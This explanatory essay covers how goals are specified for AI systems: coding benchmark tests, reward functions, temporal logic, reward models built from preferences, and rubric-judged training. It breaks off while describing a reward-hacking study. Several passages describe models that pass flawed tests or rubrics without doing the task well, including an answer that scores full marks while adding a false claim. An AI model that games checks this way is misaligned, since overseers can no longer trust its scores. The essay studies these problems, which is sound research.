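Most AI-written code is never checked against a logical contract, and its only formal criterion is a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark for coding agents, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the project's code and a bug report or feature request, and its change succeeds if it passes hidden tests. Many of those tests come from a human developer's original change and may check details that only that developer chose.

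OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too strict about how the code was written. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so working solutions failed if they didn't use that name, which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that weren't in the description. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests checked fixes for three faults.

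The audit covered only problems that the model tended to fail, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, and the audit was poorly suited to finding tests that are too permissive. But those flawed problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. They also favour models that remember the original solution. On one problem, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

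The same tests can also be too permissive. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes they reviewed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR points out that the agents, unlike a human developer, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the tests than about the limits of the agents.

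OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Some tests were too strict, and others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI explains that developers write such tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution.

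FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, instead bases its criteria on what a project's maintainers would require before merging a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing down these requirements. Some are "blockers", and a solution that misses any of them scores zero. The task's author checks whether the criteria are too permissive by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and whether they are too strict by writing a valid solution that differs from the expected one. A language model can also adapt the tests to the names an agent has chosen, which would deal with cases like `get_annotation`.

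Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a version with larger tasks and higher standards, especially for thoroughness. When the new version launched in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous one. SWE-2 fell from third to last of the six models compared, scoring 23.9%, down from 50.0%. Because the tasks and standards changed together, how much each contributed to the lower scores can't be determined from these results.

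One of the original FrontierCode tasks has a requirement that no test of a program's output could check. The agent had to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning in a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and printed the others directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, only the first line of each of these warnings will move. The maintainer made this a blocker. To judge code quality, FrontierCode has a language model assess the change against instructions in ordinary English, so this part of the criterion is not formal.

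## Which goals can reward functions and temporal logic express?

Tests and contracts are used to check a finished program, but a robot or a game-playing agent acts over many steps, so its specification has to rank policies, which are whole ways of behaving. Reinforcement learning normally does this with a reward function. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed the "reward hypothesis", which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives at each step.

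The standard version uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step: the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state that resulted. Earlier events count only if the state records them. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, their discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1. Since chance affects what happens, the value of a policy is its expected return, the average over everything that might happen. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest value.

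### Two rooms and two cloths

Suppose a robot cleans the kitchen and then the bathroom, using a red or blue cloth in each. Its owner wants it to use different cloths in the two rooms but doesn't mind which goes where. The state records only which room the robot is in. Let K(red) be the reward for using the red cloth in the kitchen and B(red) the discounted reward for using it in the bathroom, with K(blue) and B(blue) defined the same way.

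| Kitchen | Bathroom | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | blue | yes | K(red) + B(blue) |
| blue | red | yes | K(blue) + B(red) |
| red | red | no | K(red) + B(red) |
| blue | blue | no | K(blue) + B(blue) |

The robot visits each room once under every policy, so these sums are the policies' full values. The two acceptable policies have a combined value of K(red) + K(blue) + B(red) + B(blue), and so do the two unacceptable ones. No Markov reward can therefore make each acceptable policy worth more than each unacceptable one, because the acceptable pair would then have a larger total.

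The owner could give one point for using the red cloth in the kitchen and another for using the blue cloth in the bathroom. A robot trained on this reward would behave acceptably, but the reward is too strict as a specification. Using the blue cloth in the kitchen and the red one in the bathroom is just as good but earns nothing, while using one cloth for both rooms earns a point.

Adding one bit of memory to the state, to record which cloth the robot used in the kitchen, solves the problem. The reward function can then give a point in the bathroom if the robot uses the other cloth. The reward still depends on just the latest step, but only the two acceptable policies earn the point.

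In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) used an example with the same structure, in which a designer, Alice, has a task in mind for an agent, Bob. Alice can describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). They proved that, for each kind of description, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) restate this informally as the claim that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. This claim is stronger than the original theorem, and it is false for an environment with a single state, where Alice can give a reward of 1 to each acceptable action and 0 to the others.

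Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People's goals are not random sets, so these shares don't measure how often a real designer would have this problem. But Markov rewards also can't express one of the paper's more realistic goals, "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do.

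The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that takes an environment and a task and either constructs a suitable Markov reward or establishes that none exists. Alice has to know the environment, because a task can sometimes be expressed in each of two environments, but not by the same reward function. She also has to state the task as a set or ranking of policies or trajectories, since the algorithm does not translate it from natural language. Abel and colleagues note that if she thinks of the task in natural language, a reward may fail to convey it, because the two describe things at such different levels of abstraction.

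### Five conditions on a goal

Counterexamples show that the reward hypothesis has exceptions, but not where they begin and end. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes this point about the 2021 theorem. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, found an exact boundary. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions), and between gambles over histories. If the discount factor may vary from step to step, a Markov reward can represent these preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms:

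- *Completeness.* Of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence.* If A is better than B, it stays better when the same coin toss might replace either of them with C.
- *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
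- *Temporal indifference.* Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

All but temporal indifference come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Those four make it possible to give each whole history a number, and with temporal indifference that number can be split into rewards for single steps.

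The cloth goal violates temporal indifference. In the bathroom, blue is better than red after red in the kitchen, but red is better than blue after blue in the kitchen. Multiplying the difference in value between red and blue by a factor from 0 to 1 can shrink it but can't reverse it. A dislike of risk can also violate temporal indifference. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If its designer cares enough about steady earnings, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so it has to remember what that was.

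More memory deals with both cases. Bowling and colleagues point out that a reward that can depend on the entire history can represent any preferences that satisfy the other four axioms. The agent might need an impractical amount of memory, but the goal still fits the hypothesis. More memory does not help when a goal violates one of those four axioms.

A safety rule that no benefit can outweigh violates continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) state such a rule as an axiom, under which a gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe gamble. For a delivery robot, for example, delivering ten parcels might be better than delivering one, and delivering one better than causing an injury. Continuity requires that some gamble between ten parcels and an injury be exactly as good as one parcel. No such gamble exists under the rule,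 because any risk of injury makes the gamble worse than one parcel, and with no risk it is just ten parcels, which is better than one.

With a single-number reward, then, a small enough risk to safety is always worth taking for some other gain. If a robot earns 1 point for delivering a parcel and loses a million for injuring someone, it should accept a one in two million risk of injury to deliver one more parcel, because that risk lowers its expected score by only half a point. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never brings it to zero. An infinite penalty would make all risky plans equally bad, so the robot would have no reason to prefer a 1% risk of injury to a 50% risk.

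Shakerinava and colleagues use a reward with two parts instead. The robot compares plans on safety first and considers the parcels only to break ties. This expresses the rule perfectly, but the rule is extreme. Every movement of a real robot carries some tiny risk, and two plans will hardly ever be exactly equally safe, so the parcels would almost never matter. Most people who say that safety comes first probably don't mean this.

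They may mean a limit, such as "deliver as many parcels as possible with at most a 1% chance of injury". Limits can violate independence. Suppose the careful plan delivers 10 parcels at a risk of 1%, and the fast plan delivers 30 at a risk of 2%. The careful plan is better, because the fast one exceeds the limit. If the robot tosses a coin before setting out and stays parked on heads, the careful plan delivers 5 parcels on average at a risk of 0.5%, and the fast plan delivers 15 on average at a risk of 1%. The fast plan is now within the limit and delivers more, so the preference reverses.

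Tossing the coin and using the fast plan even beats always using the careful plan. But with a single-number reward, there is always a best policy that involves no coin. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) argues that living things have many goals of the first kind, such as gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget.

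At least some goals that violate the axioms are reasonable. Whether this one is depends on what the limit is for. On days when the coin sends the robot out, the risk is 2%, and an owner who objects to that must have wanted the limit to apply to each outing. But someone who runs a thousand robots and counts injuries per year cares about the average, so the coin toss makes sense for them.

### Always, eventually, until

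Linear temporal logic is a formal language for describing how something should behave over time. Computer scientists have used it since the 1970s to specify and verify systems. Its formulas combine basic statements, each true or false at any given moment, using "and", "or", "not" and some operators for time:

- G p: p is *always* true.
- F p: p is *eventually* true.
- p U q: p stays true *until* q becomes true, which has to happen at some point.

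A task for a hospital delivery robot might be

G ¬hit ∧ (¬ward U clean) ∧ F delivered

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The robot must never hit anyone, must stay out of the ward until it is clean, and must eventually deliver its parcel. Operators can also be nested. F G up, for example, describes the task of swinging a pendulum upright and then keeping it there. In the other order, G F up requires only that the pendulum keep returning to the upright position.

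Each run of the robot either satisfies the formula or violates it, and training aims to maximize the probability of satisfying it. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, explains how most methods do this. Software turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine whose state tracks progress through the task, and adds the automaton's state to the environment's state. The designer then constructs a reward for the combined state. The automaton supplies the memory, as the remedy for the cloth problem did on a smaller scale. In a related approach, called a reward machine, the designer specifies the memory directly by listing a few machine states, the events that lead from one to another, and the reward for each transition.

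### Comparing seventeen formalisms

There are many other ways to state a goal for an agent. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 of them. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They settled this question for all 289 ordered pairs. These are four of the formalisms, each with a goal that it can't express:

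| Formalism | Suited to | Example of a goal it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | gains and costs that add up step by step | use different cloths in the two rooms |
| Reward machine | the same, with a limited memory of earlier events | never leave the path, with any lasting chance of leaving counted as total failure |
| Temporal logic | conditions that a whole run meets or fails | deliver the parcel, and the sooner the better |
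| Long-run average reward | tasks that go on for ever | don't break the vase on the first day |

Temporal logic has trouble expressing "the sooner the better" because a formula is either true or false. A formula can separate deliveries within ten minutes from later ones, but in a deterministic environment it can't rank five minutes above ten and ten above twenty. Breaking the vase doesn't affect a long-run average reward, because one bad day makes no difference to an average over infinitely many days.

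A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the path at each step will almost certainly leave it eventually, so its probability of satisfying "always on the path" is 0. For a robot that never leaves, the probability is 1. A reward machine with discounting can't reproduce this jump from 0 to 1, because a slight change in the policy changes the policy's value only slightly.

Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise. They proved the part about expressiveness. For instance, reward machines, temporal logic, long-run averages and two other formalisms can each express something that the remaining four can't. They did not study how hard each formalism is to use in training, so the part about optimisation is a judgement, though a plausible one. The formalism that can express everything is a direct ranking of all policies,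 so the designer has to do the work that a specification is supposed to save. Another of the more powerful formalisms may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state. Markov rewards express less, but as Abel and Ho note, they suit dynamic programming, an efficient way of computing values that many existing algorithms rely on.

### Why "eventually" is hard to guarantee

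Even a goal that temporal logic expresses perfectly may be impossible to learn with a guarantee. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved this with an example that one can picture as a door with two buttons. A robot's goal is F inside. In one building, each press of the left button opens the door with a small probability p, each press of the right button locks it for good with the same probability, and otherwise a press does nothing. In another building, the buttons are swapped. The robot can practise as often as it likes, starting afresh each time, but it knows neither p nor which building it is in.

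If nothing happens during practice, the robot can only guess which button to use, and it has no better than an even chance of being right. A wrong guess is a disaster, since a robot that keeps pressing the wrong button will certainly lock itself out in the end. The probability that N presses reveal anything is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the chance of learning the wrong behaviour below δ, the robot needs at least

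N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

presses. For δ = 10%, that is about 1,600 presses if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p could be smaller still, no number of presses is enough for every building.

Yang and colleagues extended this argument to a general theorem. A learning algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour in every environment, from an amount of data fixed in advance, only for formulas whose truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps. "Inside within 100 steps" qualifies, but "eventually inside" and "never locked out" don't. A deadline helps because it makes very rare events unimportant. If p is one in a million, the door will almost certainly stay shut for 100 steps whichever button the robot presses, so a wrong guess barely changes its chance of success. Discounting has the same effect on rewards, which is why such guarantees are possible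 for discounted rewards.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every environment, so robots may still learn these tasks in practice. A designer who knows that p is at least one in a thousand can also work out how much practice is enough. Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026), for example, guarantees optimality in the limit of endless training. But Shao criticises earlier methods with optimality guarantees as impractical, because they need a great deal of data and have settings that nobody knows how to choose. Often the simplest solution is to set a deadline, so that "never hit anyone" becomes "hit no one in the next million steps". This loses little if the robot will wear out before then, but a longer deadline requires more practice because rarer events start to matter.

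### What the symbols refer to

All these results concern the form of a goal, and they depend on a way to tell whether the robot is clean or has hit someone. In the theorem about learning, a "labelling function" does this. It is a classifier that takes a state and returns "true" or "false" for each basic statement in the formula. The link between a symbol and the states of the world it should refer to is called grounding.

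Grounding seems manageable for the hospital robot. A scanner at the ward desk could set `delivered` to true, and a pressure sensor in the bumper could set `hit` to true. G ¬hit would then require only that the bumper sensor never fires, so `hit` would remain false even if a patient tripped over a cable that the robot was trailing.

Reward functions need grounding too, and they also need amounts. A household robot would need some way to detect a scuffed wall and a number for how bad it is. Abel and colleagues quote earlier researchers on how hard it is to choose a meaningful number for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Abel and Ho point out that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own and gets its meaning from the preferences between policies that the whole reward function represents.

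The formula G ¬harm is as well formed as G ¬hit, and software can turn it into an automaton just as easily. A two-part reward could even give it absolute priority, as in Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being. But there is no sensor for harm, so someone has to write a definition that a computer can apply to a state or a history, or train a classifier on people's judgements of examples, much as developers train reward models. If the definition or classifier misses some kind of harm, a policy can satisfy G ¬harm with probability 1 and still cause that harm.

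## How does a reward model turn a goal in words into a number?

People who can't define helpfulness can usually tell which of two answers is more helpful. A reward model is a neural network that learns from many such choices to give any answer a score. Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers with high scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe this as a shift from explicit specification to learned evaluation.

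### From guidelines to choices

Suppose the goal is "be helpful", and a user asks a chatbot to write a furious email to their landlord. Answer A is the furious email, answer B is a firm but polite one, and answer C is advice to wait a day before writing. A rater who thinks being helpful means doing what the user asks might rank them A, B, C, while one who thinks it means serving the user's interests might rank them B, C, A. Both readings are reasonable, as with "remove duplicates".

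Developers write guidelines to narrow the range of readings, but raters still have to interpret the guidelines. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines how written principles apply to a pair of answers. If at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, the principles settle the choice. If the principles conflict, or none favours either answer, the rater has to decide. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) compares this to interpreting a law, since a principle such as "avoid harm" doesn't specify how to weigh harm against free speech in a borderline case. Raters therefore add something to the goal that was not in the guidelines.

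A typical record in the preference data shows only which of two answers a rater preferred for a given prompt. It doesn't show why the rater preferred it, how strongly, or whether either answer was good.

### From choices to a score

To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

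P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which for each recorded choice is

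−log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer)).

If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Minimising the total loss finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The trained network can then score answers to prompts that no rater has seen.

This method treats all the choices as if they came from one person with fixed scores and some random error. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical" user.

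### When 51% prefer A

Suppose that 51% of raters rank the three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and 49% rank them as B, C, A. The developers collect the same large number of choices for each pair, and each answer can have any score. The loss is smallest when B scores about 0.71, A scores 0 and C scores about −0.80.

| Choice | Share of raters | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
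| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers A to C. This happens because the loss is smallest when each answer's average predicted share equals its average actual share. For A, the predicted shares of 33% and 69% average 51%, as do the actual shares of 51% and 51%. An answer with a higher average share therefore needs a higher score, and the averages are 74.5% for B, 51% for A and 24.5% for C.

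*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this holds in general. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to another one. The Borda count is an old voting rule, and there is a case for it here, since everyone ranks B first or second, whereas 49% rank A last. But neither "be helpful" nor most guidelines specify whether the majority's favourite should beat a widely acceptable compromise. The choice of fitting method decides this, usually without anyone noticing. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences likewise implicitly contains a rule for collective decisions.

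Small changes to the procedure can reverse the result:

- If the developers leave out C, A wins by 51% to 49%. If software draws the pairs at random from a large pool of answers, A comes first only when C makes up less than 2% of the pool. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many rewordings of the same answer, so the make-up of the pool is partly an accident.
- Some developers take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winners. A then comes first because it wins both of its contests.
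- The 51% could get their way by lying. If they ranked C above B, the averages would be 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters can have this incentive.

Sometimes the pooled choices don't fit any set of scores. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of raters prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Each answer would have to score about 0.69 more than the next one in the circle, which is impossible. This can happen even if every rater's own choices are consistent.

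Training can't set each of a real reward model's scores independently either, because the same weights produce all of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that if a reward model computes a weighted sum of fixed features, every rater can prefer one answer and the fitted model can still score the other higher. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a fitting method whose scores contradict unanimous and majority preferences less often.

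The choices also don't record how much an answer matters to someone. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 50, mentioning it is worth 9.2 points on average but loses four out of five comparisons. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

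Gölz and colleagues studied how much this can lower average satisfaction. In their model, Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't reduce preferences to a single score, has the best possible worst-case guarantee. It trains a policy whose answers raters would prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. For the landlord's email, that policy would always choose A. But it would still leave out the Pell Grant, because most users prefer answers without it.

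The effect also appears in real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on both together. The combined model's input did not include which criterion the rater had used. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the jailbreaks, the one trained on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%.

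The researchers then trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of the range. The best of these preferred the harmful answer for only 13.4% of the jailbreaks and was almost as good at judging helpfulness. Ranking by the low end is sensible for a chatbot, but it is a different voting rule that gives extra weight to the harshest judgements.

### From a score to a policy

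The chatbot's policy gives each possible answer a probability. Training starts from an existing policy, π₀, and looks for a policy π that makes

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

as large as possible. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β determines how much that movement costs. Developers include this term because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and a policy that moves too far may find answers that score well without being good.

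Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution. For a prompt x and an answer y,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Real training only approximates this.

Suppose the chatbot is equally likely to give A, B or C at first. With β = 1, the scores above change the probabilities to 58% for B, 29% for A and 13% for C. With β = 0.1, B's probability is over 99.9%, so users would hardly ever see A, even though raters were almost evenly divided between A and B. An answer that the starting policy would never give still has probability zero, however high its score.

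The formula also works in reverse. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

They used this expression to train a chatbot directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. They substituted it for each score in the Bradley–Terry loss, where Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both answers. The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), still uses a score, but the score is implicit in the chatbot's own probabilities.

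### What the choices leave undetermined

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several reward functions often fit even unlimited data equally well. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, so the predicted choices and the best policy stay the same.

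This is harmless for training, but it limits what the scores mean. If the polite email scores 3 and an answer to a question about tax scores 1, the comparisons are no evidence that the email is the better answer. They don't support a pass mark either, such as "show the user any answer that scores above 2". The raters only chose between answers to the same prompt, and the answer they preferred may still have been bad.

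A harder problem is separating what people want from the mistakes they make. Suppose raters keep choosing the more confident of two answers. They might value confidence, or they might want accuracy and mistake confidence for it. The recorded choices would be the same either way, but a chatbot should learn to sound more confident only if raters value confidence itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Three extreme explanations fit everything a person does:

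- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and always fails.

Scientists normally reject absurd explanations like these by preferring simpler ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that these are among the simplest explanations available in any reasonable programming language. They argue, without proving it, that a realistic account is probably more complex because it would have to describe each human bias and its strength. Simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic account from one in which the person has the opposite wants and a planner that reverses them.

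People recognise one another's mistakes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as rational, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. A machine needs such assumptions too. One, built into the Bradley–Terry model, is that raters' errors are random and become rarer as the difference in quality grows. This is reasonable for slips of attention. But if raters consistently mistake confidence for accuracy, the reward model will learn to reward confidence, and hiring more raters who make the same mistake won't correct this.

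### "Love" and "Freedom"

Where the choices give little guidance, the scores must come from other sources, one of which is the language model that developers build the reward model from. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 models. They gave each one the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every possible one-token answer. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that language models work with. Llama 3 has about 128,000 of them and Gemma about 256,000.

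One developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, but the one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the one based on Llama to variations of "Freedom". Across the ten models, the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens. In the smaller Gemma-based model, "blacks" scored about as low as "killers", which no sensible guideline would require. The researchers suggest that such low scores for words that refer to groups of people may be a side effect of training for harmlessness.

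Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the difference between Gemma and Llama more systematically. They used 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and scored words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to study values. One dictionary lists words for agency, such as "success" and "skills", and for communion, such as "love" and "friends". On prompts about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on prompts about the worst thing. The effects were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

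Comparing "Love" with "Freedom" exaggerates the difference between the two model families, because communion words outnumbered agency words on average among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The original language models showed the same difference before any training on preferences. The researchers also compared finished chatbots using the reversed policy formula, which gives the reward that would turn one model into another. They weighted the result so that words neither model would ever say didn't count. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

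Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data could remove the gap by training their own reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off without closing. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the final gap, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs. The source of the data had little effect.

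But a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with the other two remained after more than 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its values.

One-word answers are a narrow test, and neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake. Even so, the experiments show that two developers could use the same guidelines, raters and data and get different criteria because they started from different language models.

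### Is a reward model a formal specification?

A reward model is, in one sense, a formal specification. Once its weights are fixed, it produces a definite ranking of the answers to each prompt, and nobody has to interpret the word "helpful" to apply it.

A reward model can serve as a criterion for choosing between two answers, but nobody can validate it by reading it, as they can a written specification. A user can read the condition for removing duplicates and notice that it keeps one copy of each number, and a mathematician can check that one line of Lean states the Riemann hypothesis. A reward model has billions of weights, and none of them corresponds to a clause that its owner could approve or correct.

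The alternative is to test the reward model on examples. Developers can test every one-token answer, but Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token answers. They therefore rely on samples, such as the pairs of answers in RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. All ten of the models that gave their highest scores to different answers about the greatest thing had done well on RewardBench.

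The reward model only partly passes Turner's test, which is whether a text has authority over the artefact. During training it has complete authority, because the algorithm changes the policy to suit the scores and never changes the scores to suit the policy. But if developers find that the reward model gives high scores to bad answers, they retrain it. They are then treating it as an attempt to capture a goal that is still found in the guidelines and in people's judgement.

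With DPO, the specification would be the reward implicit in the chatbot's own probabilities. By the policy formula, the chatbot is always the best possible policy for that reward, so any chatbot would pass verification, however badly it behaved.

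## What happens when a language model applies criteria written in words?

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading an answer. It is written in ordinary language, so anyone can read it, unlike a reward model. In rubric-based training, each prompt has its own rubric, usually written by experts or by a language model. A language model called the judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the weighted verdicts become the reward. Developers use this method in medicine, science and other subjects where no test suite can settle whether an answer is good.

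### From verdicts to a score

Suppose a user asks what to do about a headache that has lasted three days, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Lists at least three warning signs that need urgent care | 4 |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the headache lasts more than a week | 3 |
| Explains that taking painkillers too often can cause headaches | 2 |
| Recommends an unsafe dose | −3 |

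For each criterion, the judge returns a verdict g, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A negative weight marks something undesirable, so the answer earns those points when the verdict is 0. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

(Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)) / Σ |w|

where w is a criterion's weight, Σ₊ adds up the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ adds up those with negative weights, and Σ adds up all of them. An answer that lists three warning signs and advises seeing a doctor, but doesn't mention painkillers, scores (4 + 3 + 0 + 3) / 12 = 0.83. An empty answer scores 0.25, because it recommends no unsafe dose.

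The training algorithm has the policy write a group of answers, often 16, to the same prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

This can go wrong even if every criterion is sensible. The judge might misapply a criterion. For example, if an answer lists only two warning signs and the judge accepts them as three, the answer scores 0.83 instead of 0.5. A better judge would correct that score. But another answer might meet all the positive criteria, recommend no unsafe dose and add that strong coffee cures migraine. It would score 1 even with a perfect judge, because the rubric has no criterion about false claims.

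### Misapplied criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of three models that took no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the trained model's answers against the same rubrics. In a preliminary comparison, the stronger judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of verdicts, and the weaker judge on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

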